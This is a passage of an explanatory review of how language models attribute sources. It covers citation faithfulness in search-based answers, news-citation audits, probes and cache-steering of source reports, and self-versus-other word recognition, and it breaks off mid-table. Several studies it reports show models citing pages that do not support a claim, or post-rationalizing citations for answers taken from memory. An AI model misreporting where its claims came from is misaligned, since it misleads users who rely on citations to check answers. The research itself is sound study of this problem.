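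The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The total is positive if the two texts move the weights in similar directions, so that training on the document made the answer more probable. Doing this for every document takes a lot of computation, and the weights keep changing during training, so practical methods compress the gradients and give only an estimate.

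Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tyler Chang and others in which the most influential training examples did not necessarily state the fact, although they were more likely to in larger models. There are several possible reasons. Once a model predicts a fact well, training on another page that states the fact changes the weights very little. Pages about other countries might help a model answer "Paris" by teaching it what kind of word follows "the capital of". Some answers, such as "Austin" in the Dallas example, may also combine facts from different pages.

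Even a correct citation in *CitePretrain* does not prove which text the model learned the fact from. The model was trained on each document, but also on questions and answers that restated the document's facts next to its title. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that this training links the influential example to its source, but the model may still have learned the fact mainly from the questions and answers.

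### Is this source amnesia?

The children who learned that a group of rhinos is called a "crash" were taught it in a single lesson, by a person or a puppet. Those who later credited the fact to a parent no longer connected it to that lesson. A model trained on hundreds of pages that use the word had no single lesson to connect it to. One of those pages came first in training, but it may have contributed very little to the model's ability to state the fact. For common facts like this, "source amnesia" is misleading because it implies that the model once linked the fact to a source and then lost the link.

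The comparison works better for a fact that appeared in only one document, like those in Khalifa and colleagues' biographies, because a single source taught the model that fact. But if the document had no identifier, the model was never given the information it would need to cite it. This is closer to failing to encode the source than to forgetting it. O'Neill and Chong interpret the 1991 experiment on young children as a failure to encode the source.

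When the identifier appeared at the end of the document, the model could learn the fact and the identifier without connecting them. This is a little like what happened with the children who remembered feeling the frog but couldn't say how they knew it was hard. However, those children remembered the experience that taught them the fact, while the model had learned only that one string of text followed another.

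A model could in principle develop something closer to source amnesia. To test this, researchers could train a model to cite a set of fictional documents, confirm that it cites them correctly, and then continue training it on unrelated text. If it still answered questions about the documents correctly but no longer named the right ones, it would have kept the facts but lost their sources. Researchers would also have to rule out that it had only lost the habit of citing, for example by testing whether it could pick the right title from a short list.

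## When a language model looks something up, does it cite the right source?

Current models that search the web nearly always cite pages that exist, so they avoid most of the invented references that models produce from memory. But the cited page often doesn't support the claim. Even when it does, the model may have got the answer from somewhere else.

### How a model cites the pages it finds

Most systems with search use a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

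1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages or short passages, and the software adds them to the model's context, each with a number or web address.
3. The model writes an answer and puts the number or address of a source after a claim.

The model predicts that number like any other word, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that the claim came from the source it names.

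Some systems instead have the model write the whole answer first, then search for pages that agree with it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that citations added this way can't reflect how the model reached its answer.

Models also differ in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

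### What makes a citation right

Suppose an answer makes five claims. Four of them have one citation each, and the cited pages fully support three of those four. Researchers could score the answer in three ways:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Claims that have a citation | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Citation recall | Claims that the cited pages fully support | 3 of 5 (60%) |
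| Citation precision | Citations that support their claim | 3 of 4 (75%) |

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the practice of scoring citation recall and precision claim by claim to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. Stanford HAI describes a study from the same year in which Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four early search chatbots, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations.

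None of the three measures shows whether the model relied on the page it cited. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited page and the page both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The search returns one passage stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first passage. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from that passage. The model may instead have already had the fact in its weights and then picked a passage that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

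The user sees the same words whether the model relied on the passages or its memory. To find out which it used, a researcher could replace "Berlin" with "Hamburg" in both passages and ask again. A model that relied on the passages should now answer "Hamburg", while one that still answers "Berlin" is using its memory.

A post-rationalized citation still lets a reader confirm the fact, but the model might have given the same answer whatever the page said.

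### How often the cited page supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report, and a program then matched every citation to its claims. The researchers checked whether each link opened, and another language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows six of the models, none of which is among today's strongest.

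| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A cited page can be on topic and still contradict the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a page that defines it as an infinite sum.

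The support scores may be somewhat too low. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, although the citation may have been for only the last one. The judge also marked as unsupported any claim it was uncertain about.

Other benchmarks give very different figures. DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions, has 100 expert-written tasks in 22 fields, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on this benchmark, 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search supported their claims. The same paper gives a best score of only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, which has 100 tasks based on real use of the search engine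 Perplexity. The systems and the scoring both differed, so these numbers can't show whether citations are getting better.

One reason for the spread may be that many citations support only part of a claim. A benchmark that allows only "yes" or "no" has to count these as one or the other. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations of real sources that three open models gave when answering biomedical research questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The remaining 15.9% cited the wrong paper, or 10.6% according to a second judge.

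More searching seems to make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude. The cited pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models with more pages to combine are more likely to mix up which information came from which page. But a model that has searched more may also write more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The scores for two tool calls are also probably based on few citations.

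### Audits of news answers

Journalists have run two large audits of how AI assistants credit news. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search chatbots on excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. Each chatbot had to give the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the chatbots got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

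These errors differed in kind. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes after identifying the article correctly. Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article.

Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts. Publishers have good reason to object, but a copy contains the same text and may well be the page the chatbot found. A citation to the wrong publisher can therefore still correctly identify the page the chatbot used.

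For a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of them, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot.

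That score combines claims that the cited source didn't support, missing sources, and source descriptions that were wrong or impossible to check. One answer from Gemini had several of these faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France segment but linked to a video by *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information in the answer. It also mentioned a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The Radio France segment was satire, so it would have been a poor source even if Gemini had linked to it.

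The broadcasters had told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible. This may have led an assistant to name a broadcaster whose page it had not found, so the rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by DW, one of the participating broadcasters. They had apparently not published a full repeat by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

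Invented links, at least, seem to be less of a problem now. Amani and colleagues analysed ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek chat logs donated by 613 people and found that only 1–2% of the cited web addresses were invented.

### Citing a page for an answer the model already had

Wallat and colleagues tested for unfaithful citations by planting words from a model's answer in a passage the model had no good reason to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran their own version of the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

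Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer had trained to cite documents. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it was a random document.

Khan and Bhuyan found lower rates with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B switched to a relevant passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on the three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on the fourth, which was based on other web pages. The two studies used different models and scoring, so it is unclear why their rates differ. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding right answers. This training did not make the citations noticeably more faithful, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven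 percentage points.

The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the passage about Ledger and then given the wrong citation number. The planted words also change the evidence, since a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" gives the answer some support.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B that could produce such errors. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the question and the document contained the same name, and this process seemed to run alongside the one that produced the answer.

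Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers came from memory. They used the method in the Berlin example, mostly with dates. After a model answered a question, they changed the date in every passage and asked again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new date, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

| Model | Answers from memory |
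|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The four largest models added a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers that came from memory, about as often as they did to their other answers, so a citation did not show that the model had used the passages.

The rates depend on how the researchers changed the dates. Moving a date by only 2 to 5 years, instead of the usual 18 to 40, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 8.5%. A model may accept a passage with a plausible date but reject it if the date looks absurd. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

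In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered date, noted that the source seemed wrong, and gave the real date. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate would be 20%. But these are arguably the best answers in the experiment, because they distinguish the information in the passage from what the model learned in training.

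For 220 of the claims, Qwen2.5-7B could give the original date without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220. So researchers can't tell where an answer came from just by testing what the model can answer without passages.

### Why a supporting page may not be the source

Benchmarks of support can't detect post-rationalization when the passages are accurate, because the cited page does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues also ran a standard support-checking program on their altered passages, and it did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory. They attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with their answers, but that can't be the explanation here, since the altered passages no longer contained the dates that the models gave from memory. The program apparently missed this mismatch. A better one might do well on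 altered passages, but it still couldn't identify answers from memory when the passage was accurate.

The opposite error is to use a page without citing it. In Amani and colleagues' chat logs and their tests of the same companies' models, 14% to 53% of claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% of claims had no support in any of the pages. In ChatGPT's logs, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

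These figures don't prove where the claims came from either. If five pages state the same fact, any of them could have influenced the answer, or the model could have learned it in training. Amani and colleagues could only check which pages supported each claim.

Changing the passages gives stronger evidence, but it works only for some claims. Abbas and colleagues needed a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, which they found in about 70% of answers to their main set of factual questions but only 16.5% of longer explanations. Outsiders also usually can't change the pages a commercial chatbot retrieves.

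### Do models confuse similar sources, as children do?

Young children have more trouble telling two sources apart when the sources are similar, and the planting test suggests that the same is true of models. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, planted words attracted more citations in a passage about the same topic than in one from an unrelated question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 14.8% versus 7.6% on one dataset and 9.1% versus 4.4% on another. The other two datasets showed smaller differences in the same direction.

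Benchmarks of research agents provide less evidence about similarity, because when a page fails to support a claim, the model may have confused it with another page, misread it, or answered from memory. Only the first error resembles that of a child who credits the puppet with a fact that the person taught. To identify such errors, researchers would have to look for the claim in the other pages the model read.

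The comparison fails in a more basic way because the model can usually consult the page again. The children who learned facts from a person and a puppet had to name the teacher a week later, without rewatching the videos. A model normally has the numbered passages in its context while it writes, so it still has both the source labels and the exact words, which fuzzy-trace theory would say the child has lost. The model is more like a student who writes an essay with the books open and adds the footnotes without checking them.

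The remedy is different too. The model could reread each cited page and compare it with the claim before answering. This would catch many unsupported claims, but it would miss cases where the model answered from memory and cited a page that supports the answer.

Rereading may be harder in systems that divide research among several agents. An agent that writes the final report from another agent's notes may never have had the original pages in its context. If the notes contain the facts but not their sources, the writing agent is much like a person with source amnesia, unless it can search for the pages again. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a method for tracing citation mistakes in these systems to individual agents.

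## Can a language model tell what it read in a prompt from what it learned in training?

Small open models carry information about whether an answer came from the prompt or from their weights. In one controlled experiment, the models' reports of where an answer came from depended on such information. Nobody has yet shown that these reports are accurate in ordinary use. If they were, a chatbot could warn a user that it had cited a page for something it had learned in training.

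### When the prompt contradicts memory

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer shows which source it used. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, the answer "London" comes from the prompt and "Warsaw" comes from training.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested such prompts on 31 open models. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because the smallest knew few of the answers. Several couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no contradicting information. The wording of the question also had a large effect. With Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points.

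In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested commercial models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. The table shows how often three of the models gave the false answer after reading a single false sentence. The last column is based on 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
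|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |

Without the false sentence, these models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer in memory to conflict with it. After committing to an answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 were less likely to abandon well-known facts than obscure ones. Two open models were worse at following the instruction to use their own knowledge, and still gave the false answer 51% and 71% of the time.

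Given the same false sentence in its prompt, the same model could answer from the sentence or from memory, depending on the instruction. So the sentence had not simply overwritten the memory. But this method works only when the two sources conflict. When they agree, researchers have to look inside the model.

### Forcing an answer from one source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one source can supply each answer. They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and prepared the examples separately for each of three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One passage describes the Battle of Evesham in 1265 and mentions King Henry III. With that passage, the procedure would be:

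1. Test whether the model can name Henry III without the full passage. The researchers tried a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker can't remember the name, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success was enough to count the name as known.
2. If the model knows the name, remove every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in the passage, so that the model has to read it there. Remove some other name instead, because otherwise only the passages for known names would show signs of editing.
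4. Add the beginning of a sentence that calls for the name, and record the model's activations as it completes the sentence.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. Brink and colleagues then trained probes to classify each answer as coming from the passage or from memory. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many answers of each kind a probe finds with how often it is right when it picks that kind. Guessing would score about 0.5.

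The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on activations from the end of the name and 0.92 to 0.93 on activations from the first word of the answer. Classifiers given only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the passages differed somewhat in wording, but not enough to explain the probes' success.

However, the text classifiers were not given the model's answer. A program with access to it could classify nearly every example correctly by checking whether the answer appears in the passage. The probe could similarly be detecting that the model is about to repeat a name from earlier in the text.

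### What is the probe detecting?

Brink and colleagues tested a simple version of the probe on two other sets of questions without training it further, and it was right 92% to nearly 100% of the time. But only the questions that called for reading came with a passage, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether there was one.

A better check added irrelevant passages to questions the model could already answer. The probe classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory, so it was not simply detecting that a passage was there. In a harder version for Llama, the irrelevant passage contained the right answer. The probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54%, close to guessing. Both evidently relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the passage.

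When the model had learned the answer in training and the passage also supplied it, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models tend to take an answer from the passage when it is available there. But there is no independent record of which source the model used in those cases, so the figure could also reflect the probe's sensitivity to repeated words.

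Cases where the passage contradicts the model's memory are a fairer test, because the answer shows which of the two the model used. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on these cases, although AttriWiki contains none. It did better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts, which scored 0.64 to 0.76. Its scores varied by subject, and it scored only 0.37 for Mistral on facts about companies and their products.

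The model also made more mistakes when it used the wrong source. When the passage was irrelevant and the model had to rely on memory, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probe indicated that the answer came from the passage. This is to be expected, since an irrelevant passage seldom contains the right answer. When the model lacked the fact and had to read it, answering from memory raised the error rate by about 30%. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

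Brink and colleagues did not ask the models where their answers came from, and did not change the activations to test whether the models use this information.

### A signal that may reflect dates

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, borrow the idea of reality monitoring from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay. They focus on answers that match a retrieved document but come from the model's memory, because the document was also in its training data.

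The researchers ran nine models with and without a document and measured how the document shifted the activations in each layer. They used a classifier to predict from these shifts whether the document had been in the training data. They scored the classifier by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen training document above one from outside the training data, where guessing gives 0.5. On 250 Wikipedia passages, the classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Standard methods based on how well the model predicts the text scored at most 0.60.

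Yu and colleagues describe the signal as a possible starting point for identifying sources, but they say it does not show which source the model used. A model may have seen a document in training and still take its answer from the copy in the prompt.

Even as a test of training data, the result is doubtful. The training passages came from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the classifier may only have separated older text from newer text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested a version of the same benchmark with a classifier that only counted words and never used a language model. This classifier identified 94.7% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best published method that did use a model identified 43.2%. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise concludes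 that such tests on Wikipedia distinguish time periods rather than training documents.

Yu and colleagues matched passages by topic in one check, but not by date. They report good results on a set of books, but Das and colleagues' word counts also did well there. On a third benchmark, Yu and colleagues' method did no better than chance. They attribute this to the benchmark's two groups of documents coming from different collections, but such a difference should normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

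### Asking a model where its answer came from

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked models to report the source of their answers and investigated what those reports depended on. They used four open models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then reported whether its answer came from the document ("context") or from what it had learned in training ("knowledge"). They instructed each model to use any relevant document, even one that contradicted what it had learned.

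For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected results were:

| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations of how a model arrives at its report:

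- **Rereading:** it looks at the document again and checks whether the answer is there.
- **Judging the answer:** it compares the answer with what it knows. "Tokyo" is not what it would have said by itself, so "Tokyo" must have come from the document.
- **Reading a trace:** while answering, it leaves information about the source in the cache, and it later uses that information to report.

To separate these, the researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before asking it about the source. Each word's key in the cache affects how much weight the word gets when the model processes later words, and its value holds the information passed on to them. All the documents for a question were the same length, so the researchers could copy parts of the cache from one run to another without shifting any words.

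### Changing the document and moving the trace

In the first experiment, the model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada. If the model reread the document to produce its report, it should have stopped reporting "context". None of the four models ever did, although every model could quote the replacement when asked. Similarly, after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that gave Paris as the capital did not make it report "context".

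The second experiment used two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". In one, the document gave the answer and the model reported "context". In the other, the document was about snow and the model reported "knowledge". When the researchers copied the cache for the question and answer from the first run into the second, the model reported "context", even though its document was still about snow. Copying in the other direction produced "knowledge", even though the document still gave the answer. In all four models, every eligible report matched the run the cache came from. Copying from a run with the same kind of document didn't change any reports.

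The question and answer were worded identically, so something in the cache must have made the model's reports differ. With longer passages adapted from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of the reports followed the copied cache, and changing the document still had almost no effect.

The cache for the question mattered more than the cache for the answer. In three of the models, copying only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of the reports when both runs had given the same answer, while copying only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore existed before the model began to answer. Results for the larger OLMo model were more mixed.

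### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues next looked for a simple pattern within the trace in the two smaller models. For each layer, they averaged the values over many facts and subtracted the average for irrelevant documents from the average for supporting ones. The difference is a direction, *d*. They then changed the values for the question and answer to

*V′* = *V* ± *α* × *d*

where *α* sets the strength of the change. Adding *d* makes the cache look more as if the document had supported the answer, and subtracting it does the opposite.

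At a strength of 3, this reversed between 98.9% and 100% of the reports across all four kinds of document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The researchers fitted the direction on some kinds of fact and tested it on others, so it was not specific to one kind, such as capitals. In the two main tests, the models could still repeat their answer and quote the document after their reports had changed, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation.

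But a strength of 3 is three times the average difference between the two kinds of run. At the natural strength of 1, every condition changed fewer than half of the reports, and some changed none. The researchers therefore ran another test, on keys as well as values, that used only differences found in real runs. The table shows how often the source report changed.

| What the researchers copied from the other run | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
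|---|---|---|
| The whole cache for the question and answer | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except the part along the fitted directions | 1.1% | 0% |
| Only the part along the fitted directions | 97.9% | 100% |

These directions accounted for about 12% to 16% of the difference in values between two runs and 25% to 36% of the difference in keys. Most of the difference between the runs therefore had little effect on the report.

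The directions also influenced the answer itself. Steering the values while the model was still answering could make it switch between "Tokyo" and "Paris" against its instructions. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's, and steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions usually had little effect, though they switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document.

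### Was the evidence used or only available?

These results don't show that the source reports were true. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which both the answer and the report matched what they expected. Usually at least 92% of runs met this condition, but just over 80% did for one model with irrelevant documents. But when the document gives Paris as the capital of France and the model already knows it, "context" is the expected report whether the model read the answer or recalled it. The trace may record that the document contained the answer, that the model took the answer from it, or both.

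The importance of the question's cache fits the first possibility, since a model can work out that a document is relevant before it answers. The effect of steering on answers fits the second better. Both could be true if the model uses a document's relevance to choose which source to answer from.

Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the false document and changing only the instruction, which told the model either to follow the document or to prefer its own knowledge. In 78% of Qwen's items and 48% of OLMo's, all the answers and reports changed as expected, so a model could answer "Paris" and report "knowledge" even with a relevant document in the prompt. A direction fitted to this contrast also changed some reports. But the model could have based its report on the instruction, or on the mismatch between "Paris" and a document about Tokyo. To rule this out, researchers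 would need cases where the document and memory agree and they know which one the model used.

The experiment also used only one wording of the source question, and the steering tests used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The dialogues were very short, and the source question came straight after the answer, which may have made the task much easier. Ranjan and colleagues tested models on a related task, recognising their own words, and found that they were perfect when asked immediately but poor after a block of other items.

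### Do models know more than they report, as some children do?

In the tunnel game, many of the children Haigh and Robinson tested could say who had felt the toy but not how they themselves knew which toy it was. A model with a readable trace also contains information about the source that it might not report. However, the children revealed what they knew by answering another question, while a probe can reveal information that the model has no way of using, much as a brain scan might reveal something that a child could not.

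The similarity would also require cases in which the trace is right but the report is wrong. Brink and colleagues collected no source reports, and Afendulev and colleagues excluded unexpected ones. In the runs that Afendulev and colleagues kept, the trace almost completely determined the report, whereas the children had relevant information that their answers to "How do you know?" did not reflect.

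Some of the edited runs come closer to the children's failure. When the researchers copied only the question's cache from a run with a neutral document, models that had read about Tokyo and answered "Tokyo" often reported "knowledge" as the source. In 83% of such cases for OLMo-3-7B and 97% for Qwen3-8B, the model reported "knowledge" but could still find "Tokyo" in the document. It therefore had the information it needed to infer the source, as did the children who could repeat what the better-informed player had told them. Unlike the children, the models made this mistake because researchers had edited their cache. The failure was much rarer in the larger Qwen model, at 26%.

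Researchers could look for natural cases by giving models AttriWiki passages and asking them to report their source after each answer. The dataset determines which source was available, so wrong reports would be easy to identify. If a probe still classified those answers correctly, the models would have information they failed to report. To match the children, they would also have to show it in their behavior, for example in a version of Robinson and colleagues' doubt test.

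### A source label or a clue?

Under the source-monitoring framework, people typically infer where a memory came from instead of reading the source from a label. A direction in a model's activations that nearly determines which source the model reports looks more like a label. The same direction works for different kinds of fact and accounts for a small part of the difference between runs, and the models in the experiment did not appear to check it against the document.

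But something can strongly control the report without being a label. Suppose a researcher made an imagined event as vivid in someone's memory as a real one. The person might then say that it had really happened, perhaps every time in a simple enough experiment, but they would still be inferring the source from vividness. Similarly, the fitted directions may represent how well the document matched the question, and the model may infer "context" from a good match.

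The directions' effect on answers also counts against a simple label, because a label attached to a finished answer would record its source without helping to choose it. Although one direction per layer is enough for the question and one for the answer, these directions vary across layers and between question and answer. Afendulev and colleagues say that the directions "do not define one global source variable".

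The evidence so far suggests that the mechanism is compatible with the framework's quick, heuristic kind of judgement, but that it weighs different qualities much less than the framework says people do. The task may explain some of this simplicity. The model had two possible answers, one short document and no delay, so a single clue was enough. A person who has just read a sentence also has little need to reconstruct where it came from.

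The trace is also narrower than human source memory. It lies in the cache of one conversation and only distinguishes the document from everything else the model knows. When the model reports "knowledge" as the source of a fact, it therefore doesn't identify the book, web page or person the fact came from. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a similar trace survives from training.

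## Can a language model tell its own words from someone else's?

Some language models can tell their own words from someone else's, but not reliably. When researchers asked six open models which words in a conversation they had made up themselves, most did no better than chance if other words came in between. Claude models usually deny writing a random word that a researcher has inserted into their turn, but they may only be detecting that the word doesn't fit the context.

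Telling one's own words from another's is a form of reality monitoring, which still gives six-year-olds some trouble. In a chatbot, a failure to do this could make errors persist. If a model guesses a date and later attributes it to the user, it loses a good reason to treat the date as uncertain.

### The word-pair task

Ranjan and colleagues adapted their test from one used on people. Each trial has four steps:

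1. The model receives two words and has to copy the second, or receives one word and a blank and has to fill the blank. PsychScanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, a guide to the software that the researchers built for the experiment, shows part of a real run. Gemma 3 12B copied "sweet" after "sugar" and filled the blank after "sandpaper" with "rough".
2. The model rates how related the two words are, from 0 to 100.
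3. It says whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own).
4. It rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

Four of the six models were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4, which is larger but uses only some of its weights for each word.

In the first experiment, the source question came within the same trial, either in the same reply as the other steps or a few turns later. Each model judged 144 of its own words and 144 supplied words in each version. All six models identified all of their own words.

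That perfect score is less impressive given the results for words the user supplied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of these right in the single-reply version and 100% over several turns. But Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right over several turns, so it claimed more than half of the user's words along with all of its own. A model that answered "internal" every time would also have a perfect score on its own words.

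Some of these errors began as copying failures. In the single-reply version, Gemma 3 12B failed to reproduce the supplied word 63.2% of the time. If a model writes its own word instead of the supplied one, "internal" is arguably the right answer. Over several turns, the same model copied much better but still identified the source of only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly. The other models rarely misjudged the source of a word they had copied correctly.

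### Asking after a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with blanks. It then received the first word of each pair again and had to identify where the second word had come from. In half of the runs, it received feedback after every answer. Ranjan and colleagues ran each combination of model, list length and feedback 200 times. The table shows the average results.

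| | Supplied words right | Own words right |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Without feedback, the models appear to have been twice as good at identifying supplied words as at identifying words they had generated. Ranjan and colleagues read this as support for the source-monitoring framework. They argue that the delay removed a shortcut, so the models had to rely on the qualities of what they remembered, and that supplied words carry richer perceptual and contextual detail.

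### Discrimination and bias

Before accepting that reading, it helps to separate two things that affect the scores. Discrimination is how well a model tells the two kinds of word apart. Response bias is its tendency to prefer one answer whatever the word. Psychologists calculate both from two percentages: *H*, the share of its own words that a model calls its own, and *F*, the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls its own. Then

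*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 25% becomes −0.67. A *d′* of zero means no discrimination. A positive *c* means a leaning towards "supplied". Here are three imaginary models:

| Imaginary model | Supplied words right | Own words right | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
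| Knows nothing, says "supplied" three quarters of the time | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Knows something, has no bias | 75% | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |
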